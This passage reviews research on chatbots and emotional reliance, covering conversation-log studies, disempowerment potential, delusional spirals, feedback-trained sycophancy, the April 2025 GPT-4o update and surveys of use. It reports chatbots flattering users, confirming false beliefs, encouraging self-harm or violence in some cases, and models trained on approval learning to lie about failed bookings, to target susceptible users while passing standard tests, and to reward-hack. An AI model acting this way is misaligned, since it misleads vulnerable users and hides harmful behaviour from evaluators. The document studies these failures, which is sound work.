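Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a model to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling a user "honey". The researchers focused on heavy users of the voice mode, meaning anyone who was among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of voice users.

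The heavy users showed every sign more often, but even among the roughly 6,000 who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most signs rarely or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group.

The researchers also followed the heavy users for up to three months. Most showed the signs about as often as before or less often, while a small group showed them more often. OpenAI did not know enough about these people to say why. A person's conversations may grow more emotional because they are getting attached to the chatbot, or because of something else in their life, such as the death of a parent.

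The logs can also give a misleading impression of a feature's effects. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion appeared between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the 28-day trial that accompanied the log study, which randomly assigned people to type or talk, the chatbot showed more signs of emotion in text than in either voice. The trial used specially instructed voices, so the comparison is not exact, but people who choose to talk aloud to a chatbot probably differ from those who type, or want different things from it.

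### Disempowerment potential

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones in which a person might become disempowered. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

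Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could disempower the user, regardless of whether it did.

| Kind of potential | What happens | Example from the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot may lead the user to false beliefs | A user suspects surveillance, and the chatbot treats a technical glitch as proof |
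| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over a moral judgement | The chatbot declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave |
| Action distortion | The user hands over an action that expresses their values | A user asks what to write to a romantic interest and sends the chatbot's words unchanged |

A first model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three kinds of disempowerment potential. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential of each of the other two kinds occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in an acute crisis, which the researchers treated as a risk factor and not as disempowerment in itself.

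Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal conversations. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The rate across all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly uses a chatbot to talk about their marriage.

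If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate below one in 1,000 means that fewer than 100,000 of them have severe potential of a given kind. At the measured rate of 0.076%, 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential. The first model missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, but correcting for this raises the rate only to about 0.084%. The calculation assumes that Claude's rate applies to the other chatbot. It also counts conversations rather than people, and one person could have dozens of conversations.

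The number of people harmed could be much smaller, because potential harm doesn't always become actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who knows more and controls the prescriptions but may use that position well. Their framework also assumes that people should work out their values for themselves. Someone who would ask a priest for a firm moral verdict might not accept that getting one from a chatbot puts them at risk.

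The severity ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level difference can mean that the model rated a conversation severe when a person would rate it moderate.

In the cases with potential for reality distortion, the chatbot more often enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected than invented something itself, which it rarely did. The user then built on the confirmation. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. For example, a user might ask whether her brother was a narcissist, and the chatbot would say that he clearly was. Most of these conversations escalated. When people handed over moral judgements or actions to the chatbot, their requests more often stayed at about the same level.

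### Signs that something happened

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). Some users reported ending relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. Others said they had sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

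The researchers consider these rates a likely lower bound, because the logs don't show when a person follows bad advice and never mentions it again. Other errors may inflate the rates. The model that classified these conversations had only the text written by the user and Claude, so it could not check whether a suspicion was true. It may have misclassified, for example, people who were right that a former partner was stalking them.

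Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation on its own to protect privacy. This kind of analysis would miss subtle persuasion spread over many sessions, which particularly concerns Mitchell and colleagues. A user's view of a brother or a government could change completely over a year without any single conversation looking severe.

### A rise in feedback, and approval of the flagged conversations

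Anthropic keeps conversations for only a limited time, but keeps them longer if users share them by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for a trend in more than 500,000 of these shared conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

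The rise began soon after the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the releases cannot fully explain it. Personal topics became more common in the feedback, though the rate also rose within the highest-risk topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot.

A change in who sends feedback could also produce the trend. Suppose that 10 out of 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and the other 90 are complaints about faulty code. If better models halve the complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 10% to 18%, even though their number stays the same. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. A company could tell them apart by keeping a small random sample of anonymised conversations each month and grading them all with the same classifier.

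Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and did so consistently across topics. This matters because developers may use such ratings in training. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, which they may not have noticed was false. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret.

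The ratings do not show that users prefer disempowering replies to better ones, because nobody saw an alternative reply to the same message. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is stronger evidence of such a preference, since it randomly assigned people to receive affirming replies and they still rated them higher. The logs show a similar preference among people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes.

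### Conversations of people with delusional beliefs

Clio discards small groups, so it is poorly suited to studying rare and extreme cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, instead asked people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to share their conversations. They analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, many of whom came from a support group. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

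The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviours, such as a user assigning personhood to the chatbot. They then used a language model to check every message for these behaviours. It flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, for example by saying that an idea could be worth billions.

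Moore and colleagues also report that the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic was more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that only summarize what the user said, as a good listener would, so the figure for grand significance is more informative.

Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged on the most serious topics. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for thoughts of violence. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. After the violent ones, it encouraged the user in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 17%. One passage in the paper gives 17% as the rate of encouragement, which is probably a mistake. These percentages come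 from a few dozen messages by a handful of people, so they are not general failure rates.

After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Moore and colleagues conclude that such themes "promoted" very long conversations, but a correlation cannot establish this, because a person who has fallen in love with a chatbot would probably both say so and keep writing. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages.

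The study shows what can happen in severe cases, but not how often they occur, because the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and such users might have received just as much flattery. The logs contain no diagnoses, so they rarely show whether a person's illness began before the conversations. Clinical reports can sometimes provide that information.

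*DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer chatbots on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and compares the new replies with the original ones. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours typical of these spirals. Giving each model the same user messages allows a fair comparison, which ordinary logs do not. But the users wrote those messages to the original chatbot, and might have written something quite different to one that had disagreed in the first week.

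### Public and donated logs

Researchers without access to a company's logs often use WildChat, the public collection in which Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in. Its users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access without an account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that they may have had lower incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to test the model with prohibited content. The paper still describes WildChat as probably the best public data set of its kind.

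WildChat is less suitable for following a person over time because it identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. People in the same office can share an address, and one person can use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations from addresses that appeared in more than three countries or had more than 161 conversations. It also left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of a surge in activity that did not look like conversation. Qiu and colleagues had the same difficulty telling people apart when they followed heavy users.

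Donated logs solve this problem, since each archive belongs to a known person. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories, gave them to the researchers, and answered a survey. Participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded people who tried the chatbot and gave up. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, about 160 per person. The archives go back to each person's first conversation, so researchers can follow one person over time, which Sharma and colleagues could not do with single Claude conversations.

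Outside researchers who study companion services have little to work with except transcripts that users donate. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 from users of Replika and Character.AI. After the researchers removed very short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, 145 remained. The sample therefore depends on which conversations donors chose to share and on what the researchers filtered out.

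Even a complete archive covers only one service. Someone who writes work e-mails with ChatGPT and discusses their marriage with Replika would seem never to confide in a chatbot if researchers saw only the ChatGPT archive. Researchers could ask donors for their histories from every chatbot they use, and interview them a few months later about what they did after the conversations ended.

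## How users' reactions change later models

Companies rarely publish how a thumbs-up changes a later model. However, OpenAI has explained one failure of the process in detail, Meta has published an experiment on live users, and other researchers have reproduced parts of the process with simulated users.

### From a rating to a new model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. The model then replies to many prompts, several reward signals score the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for its models), and whether users like it.

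The model that learns from people's comparisons, known as a preference model, gives each reply a score. The standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is A's score minus B's score

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. When users give a thumbs-up to one reply instead of comparing two, the developer can train a similar model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

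Suppose people compare two replies to the woman who quarrelled with her brother, one flattering and one frank, and 55 in 100 prefer the flattering one. Its score is then 0.2 points higher. Suppose also that the chatbot currently flatters in 30% of its replies to messages like hers. The developer trains it towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, which for two kinds of reply comes to:

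new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β*d*)

The number β is the optimisation pressure, and it is higher when the penalty is weaker. In this invented example, each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.22.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Flattering replies if 55% of raters prefer flattery | Flattering replies if 55% prefer frankness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
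| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

Training can therefore produce a chatbot that flatters nearly everyone even if only a slight majority of raters prefer flattery. The network that learned to call faces sad amplified a small bias for a similar reason. After release, users rate the new version, and the developer can use those ratings to train the next one. But if nearly all the new replies are flattering, the ratings show little about whether users would have liked a frank reply.

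Training can increase flattery even when flattering replies have a lower average score than frank ones. Suppose ten flattering replies are equally common, and raters prefer nine of them to a frank reply 60% of the time. The tenth congratulates someone on stopping their medication, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. This reply pulls the average score for flattery below the frank reply's score. Unless the training pressure is very light, flattery still increases, because training nearly eliminates the tenth reply and makes the other nine more common.

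### Do real ratings favour agreement?

People who rate AI replies often prefer those that agree with the user, though not in most cases that researchers have tested. An analysis of human preference data, led by Mrinank Sharma, found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues later noted that this held after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

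Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available preference models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The same training method can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

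The questions had known answers, and the researchers had instructed a model to write the replies that agreed with users and those that corrected them. Family quarrels have no known answers, so raters may have less reason to reward a correction there. The preference models were also public, and companies' own models may differ.

Who rates the replies may matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own messages reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they believe the mistakes in those messages. Shapira and colleagues did not test this, but if they are right, a user's thumbs-up is a riskier training signal than a paid independent rater's judgement.

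The ratings also cover only a small part of people's chatbot use. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained written feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". If people mainly rate replies that move or annoy them, training will give those replies more weight than they have in ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

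On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

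The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the company said that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In some cases, memory made the sycophancy worse.

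The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who liked it. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

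By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

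Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Four of them said that users in the trial were also more likely to return to the new version daily. The reporters also found that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself one of the updates that Sam Altman later described as too sycophantic. The company kept it because it had improved at science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

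The episode is good evidence that OpenAI trained on users' ratings and released a more sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the change. The causal claim comes from OpenAI's own diagnosis, in which the company lists several possible causes and uses the word "likely". OpenAI did not report comparing the update with an otherwise identical one trained without the ratings, which it would need to do to isolate their effect.

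### What attached users did when OpenAI withdrew the model

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or similar, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts of committed protesters, so the percentages don't measure how common such feelings were among users in general.

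OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. The dispute continued, partly because from September ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever one the user had chosen. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them into categories. Wu found that users also objected to changes in the model's behaviour and to how OpenAI managed its retirement.

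OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the company had 800 million users, the weekly figure Hill and Valentino-DeVries give for late 2025. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were again protesting, partly because they found the newer model cold.

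OpenAI says that feedback from subscribers who missed GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a friendly style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Commercial pressure also favored warmer models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

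This may be the best-documented case of the slow feedback loop outside a laboratory. People used GPT-4o, a warm model, for more than a year, and some became attached to it. Their reaction to losing it influenced later models through protest and the fear of losing customers, rather than through a reward signal. It is less clear how much GPT-4o created its users' taste for warmth, because some had probably wanted a warm chatbot all along and no one measured their preferences before they started using it.

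### Experiments on training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the loop several times. In each round, language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers trained a chatbot on those ratings, then used the trained version to collect conversations for the next round. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in most of their tests.

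The experiment used four kinds of conversation: talk about personal problems, help with bookings, advice on risky decisions, and political questions. Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to support harmful wishes, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political opinions. It learned to do this because the simulated users gave it better ratings when it did, not because anyone had told it to.

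The researchers then made only some of the users in the personal conversations susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and earlier messages. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A simplified calculation shows why training can lead a chatbot to treat users differently. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, while one that distinguishes the two groups and gives each what it approves of gets all 100. The gain is small, but training can still produce the second chatbot.

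Such a chatbot is hard to detect because a test that averages over ordinary users will mostly record good behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot trained on the filtered data tried to talk users out of the trip instead of falsely confirming bookings.

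The result depends on simulated ratings, which Williams and colleagues accept are not representative of real users. They also call one of their four settings unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of people plausibly do reward replies that harm them, and that this is enough to produce the effect in training. The experiment supports the second claim, but it can't show how many such people there are or whether a company's safeguards would stop the effect. The models were also small by current standards, though Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

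Other studies cover some of what the simulation left out. At about the same time, Wen and others had real evaluators judge answers to factual and programming questions, and found that training on human feedback made models better at misleading the evaluators. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful, and also more deceptive.

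In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used real users' reactions to train a model to predict which replies from the company's assistant would receive a heart, known as a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of the assistant, varying only how much weight predicted hearts had alongside helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them.

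| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give about one heart per 1,000 replies, so the 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

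The three versions make this study much stronger evidence than the GPT-4o episode that users' reactions can change a model's manner. But Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or how users were affected. They also calculated the uncertainty as if every message came from a different person. Messages from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the 9.7% increase, which was barely statistically significant, is less certain than their calculation suggests.

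### How much of today's sycophancy comes from ratings

These studies show that ratings can reward sycophancy and that training can amplify it, but the evidence that ratings cause most of the sycophancy in current chatbots is mainly indirect. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how much comes from this stage of training and how much from the text that models first learn from, which includes many people agreeing with each other. Shapira and colleagues describe earlier evidence on the role of human feedback as mostly observational.

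Changes in training have also made it harder to attribute a chatbot's sycophancy to user ratings. When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to discourage it, though other signals may still have favoured it. Any sycophancy that remains in a chatbot could come from user ratings, the examples it imitated, or a penalty that was too weak. Meta's design could separate these explanations if a company added a measure of sycophancy and published the results.

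### Chats, AI-written text and written principles

Users can influence a later model without rating anything. A message like "no, shorter" shows what was wrong with the previous reply. *Feedback by Design* describes methods that search stored conversations for such corrections and turn them into training data. Meta's team also took prompts from real conversations, so what people asked about helped determine what the next model was trained on.

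If the woman objects to a frank reply and the chatbot then gives her a softer one, these methods can treat the second reply as a correction, even if the first was upsetting but not wrong. A model trained on many such exchanges could learn to give the softer reply first. The chatbot's habit of yielding under pressure would then pass to later models, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

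Models also learn from text that other models wrote. OpenAI fine-tunes on ideal replies written by people or by existing models, so a phrase or a habit of flattery can pass from one generation to the next if the company's checks miss it. This can also happen more slowly through the web, when people publish essays and posts that a chatbot helped to write and developers later collect them as training text. Any one user's influence on later models is tiny in this case, and it is hard to trace because AI-written text is seldom labeled.

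Written principles reduce the dependence on ratings. In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often generate training data from a document stating how the model should behave, although human feedback remains central. A principle such as "do not flatter" doesn't weaken because users enjoy flattery, but the principle has to affect training and testing to make a difference. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company's release process had no specific test for it, which helps explain why the review missed the problem.

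A model that judges replies by the principles can also share the raters' preferences. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Users had also approved of such conversations more than average, so neither the model nor the users reliably discouraged them.

### Training for longer-term interests

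If ratings mislead because people give them before they know a reply's consequences, developers could ask for them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with simulated shoppers in *RLHS*. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the shopper had to rely on its advice. In the standard version, another language model rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight version, the rater first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as whether a new television had the resolution the shopper wanted.

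When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell, until the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and real value. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and course advice, and their study with human participants also favoured the hindsight version.

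The method works because the chatbot can no longer raise its rating by creating false hopes. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as the chatbot's claims do not influence the simulation. Whether a television has the right resolution is a simple matter of fact. Simulating what happens after the woman apologises to her brother is harder, because the developer would need a good model of him and the only information about him comes from her.

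Companies could wait for real outcomes instead, but they need to choose the right ones. Return visits are the easiest to count, and users returned more often to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But a person may come back every day because the chatbot helps or because they have stopped talking to anyone else. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes signals such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals, in a mode that users would choose for themselves. No trial has yet tested whether people would choose that mode or benefit from it.

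OpenAI has relied more on experts. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health specialists, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that this reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. The figure doesn't measure whether users recovered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in a comparison that month, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

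The users who called GPT-5 cold were objecting to a model that had become safer in this respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the general difficulty of training a model for wellbeing, which requires weighing what people want in the moment against what they say they want after reflection. Ratings collected after several weeks would capture some of that reflection, and in the British trial of friendly chatbots, people's enthusiasm had largely faded by then. But the chatbot would also have had weeks to influence the people giving the ratings. For example, a woman who has stopped speaking to her brother on its advice may sincerely report that the advice was good.

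## Surveys, interviews and case reports

Logs and training records cover only people who already use a particular chatbot, so researchers survey a sample of a country's population to learn how many people use chatbots for advice or company. In a large American survey from 2026, 10% of adults said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Some other surveys give much higher figures, in one case more than half, partly because they asked different questions. Interviews help explain what such use means to people, while psychiatric case reports and lawsuits describe individuals who came to serious harm.

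### How many people turn to chatbots for advice and company

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" and "for companionship". Among these users, 20% said yes to the first and 8% to the second, according to *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which gives the full wording of the questions. Because 49% of adults used chatbots, these figures represent 10% and 4% of all adults.

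Several other surveys asked related questions. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers American teenagers, who were recruited through their parents. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, surveyed a slightly older group. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom surveyed children for *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Also in Britain, Kirk and colleagues surveyed adults before their four-week trial of friendly chatbots.

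| Survey | Sample | Use in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever, for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same | Ever, for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ever, for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND, in The Washington Times | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | For advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
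| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | In the past year, for companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 33% |
| Ofcom | 2,004 UK children aged 8–17, August–September 2026 | For company or someone to talk to | 9% of chatbot users |

The use of chatbots for emotional support falls steeply with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports it among 20% of Americans aged 18 to 29, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of older people. The share who use chatbots for medical advice falls less steeply, from 27% in the youngest group to 11% in the oldest. Older people's reluctance to use chatbots therefore explains only part of the difference in emotional use.

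In the British trial sample, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support at least once in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Kirk and colleagues also found that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT were far more commonly used for this than products designed for companionship, so a survey that asked only about companion apps would miss most of this use.

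Ofcom published its survey of children on 24 November 2026 together with *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions and online safety. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article from the Irish online-safety site Children of the Digital Age, describes the discussion paper as concerned with risks beyond individual harmful messages. Ibrahim and colleagues had the same concern in their paper on interaction harms. The article gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends and comes to rely on it instead of talking to them. A one-time survey cannot detect this, because it records that a child talks to a chatbot for company but not what has changed since the child began.

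### Why the estimates differ

The choice of denominator alone can double a figure, as the American survey shows, and it complicates comparisons between Ofcom's reports. The 9% in November was a share of children who use chatbots. If 81% of children use them, that is about 7% of all children online. According to DIGIT, an Ofcom report from earlier in the year gave a figure of 11% for children who had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". DIGIT presents this as a share of all children aged 8 to 17. The different wording could explain the apparent fall. It is also unclear which ages the 81% covers, because Children of the Digital Age gives it for ages 8 to 17 and Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* for ages 11 to 17.

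Wording matters at least as much. The woman who quarrelled with her brother might say that she uses a chatbot for advice, hesitate over "emotional support" and reject "companionship", although all three questions concern the same conversations. More people say yes to a broader question. In a survey by Uswitch, a British price-comparison company, 43% of adults said they had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, most often health, money or a career (Advanced Television's *Research* (2026)). Many of them may have wanted only practical information, such as how a pension works.

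Estimates of AI companion use also depend on how surveys define "companion". Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, and two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. In the British trial sample, only 5% reported using AI designed for companionship. Age explains some of this gap, but Autonomy's survey probably also used a broader definition.

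Some differences in survey results come from who answers. People who sign up for a month of conversations with a chatbot probably use AI more than most, and Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were much more likely to have used it for company or support. Their participants matched the British population on census characteristics such as age and sex, but could still have been more enthusiastic about AI. The 33% may therefore be too high for the country as a whole, and its gap with the American 10% is poor evidence of a national difference. To compare the two countries, researchers would need to ask comparable samples the same question.

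A survey for George Mason University is harder to explain. In December 2025, 53.6% of the 507 American adults surveyed said they used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. That is more than the share of adults who used a chatbot for any purpose in Pew's survey two months later. Chance would normally move a result from a sample of this size by only about 4 points either way. The sample may have included unusually many AI users, or respondents may have counted any use of a chatbot that they found soothing. Pew's figure deserves more weight because its sample was ten times as large and came from a panel of randomly selected adults.

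Surveys also go out of date. RAND's estimate rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Some of that rise could come from a change in the question's wording, since an author's description of the earlier survey in PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* lists feeling sad, angry or nervous, but not stressed. Under-reporting may also make the estimates too low. Nearly two thirds of the young people who sought such advice had told nobody, according to KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), and some may not tell a pollster either.

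These survey results are compatible with the finding that fewer than 2% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection, because the surveys count people rather than messages. Companies could connect the two measures by publishing how many of their users have such conversations, and how often. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) similarly recommends that the AI Security Institute ask companies what share of use is parasocial, meaning that the user forms a one-sided social bond.

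### What users think chatbots do to them

More Americans say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, but few users think chatbots have harmed their own relationships. In a Pew survey of 3,488 Americans in June 2026, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19% said they do more to help (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*). Among adults under 30, who use chatbots most for support, 49% said they do more to hurt (Pew Research Center, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). When Gottfried and colleagues asked users about their own relationships with other people, 72% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt.

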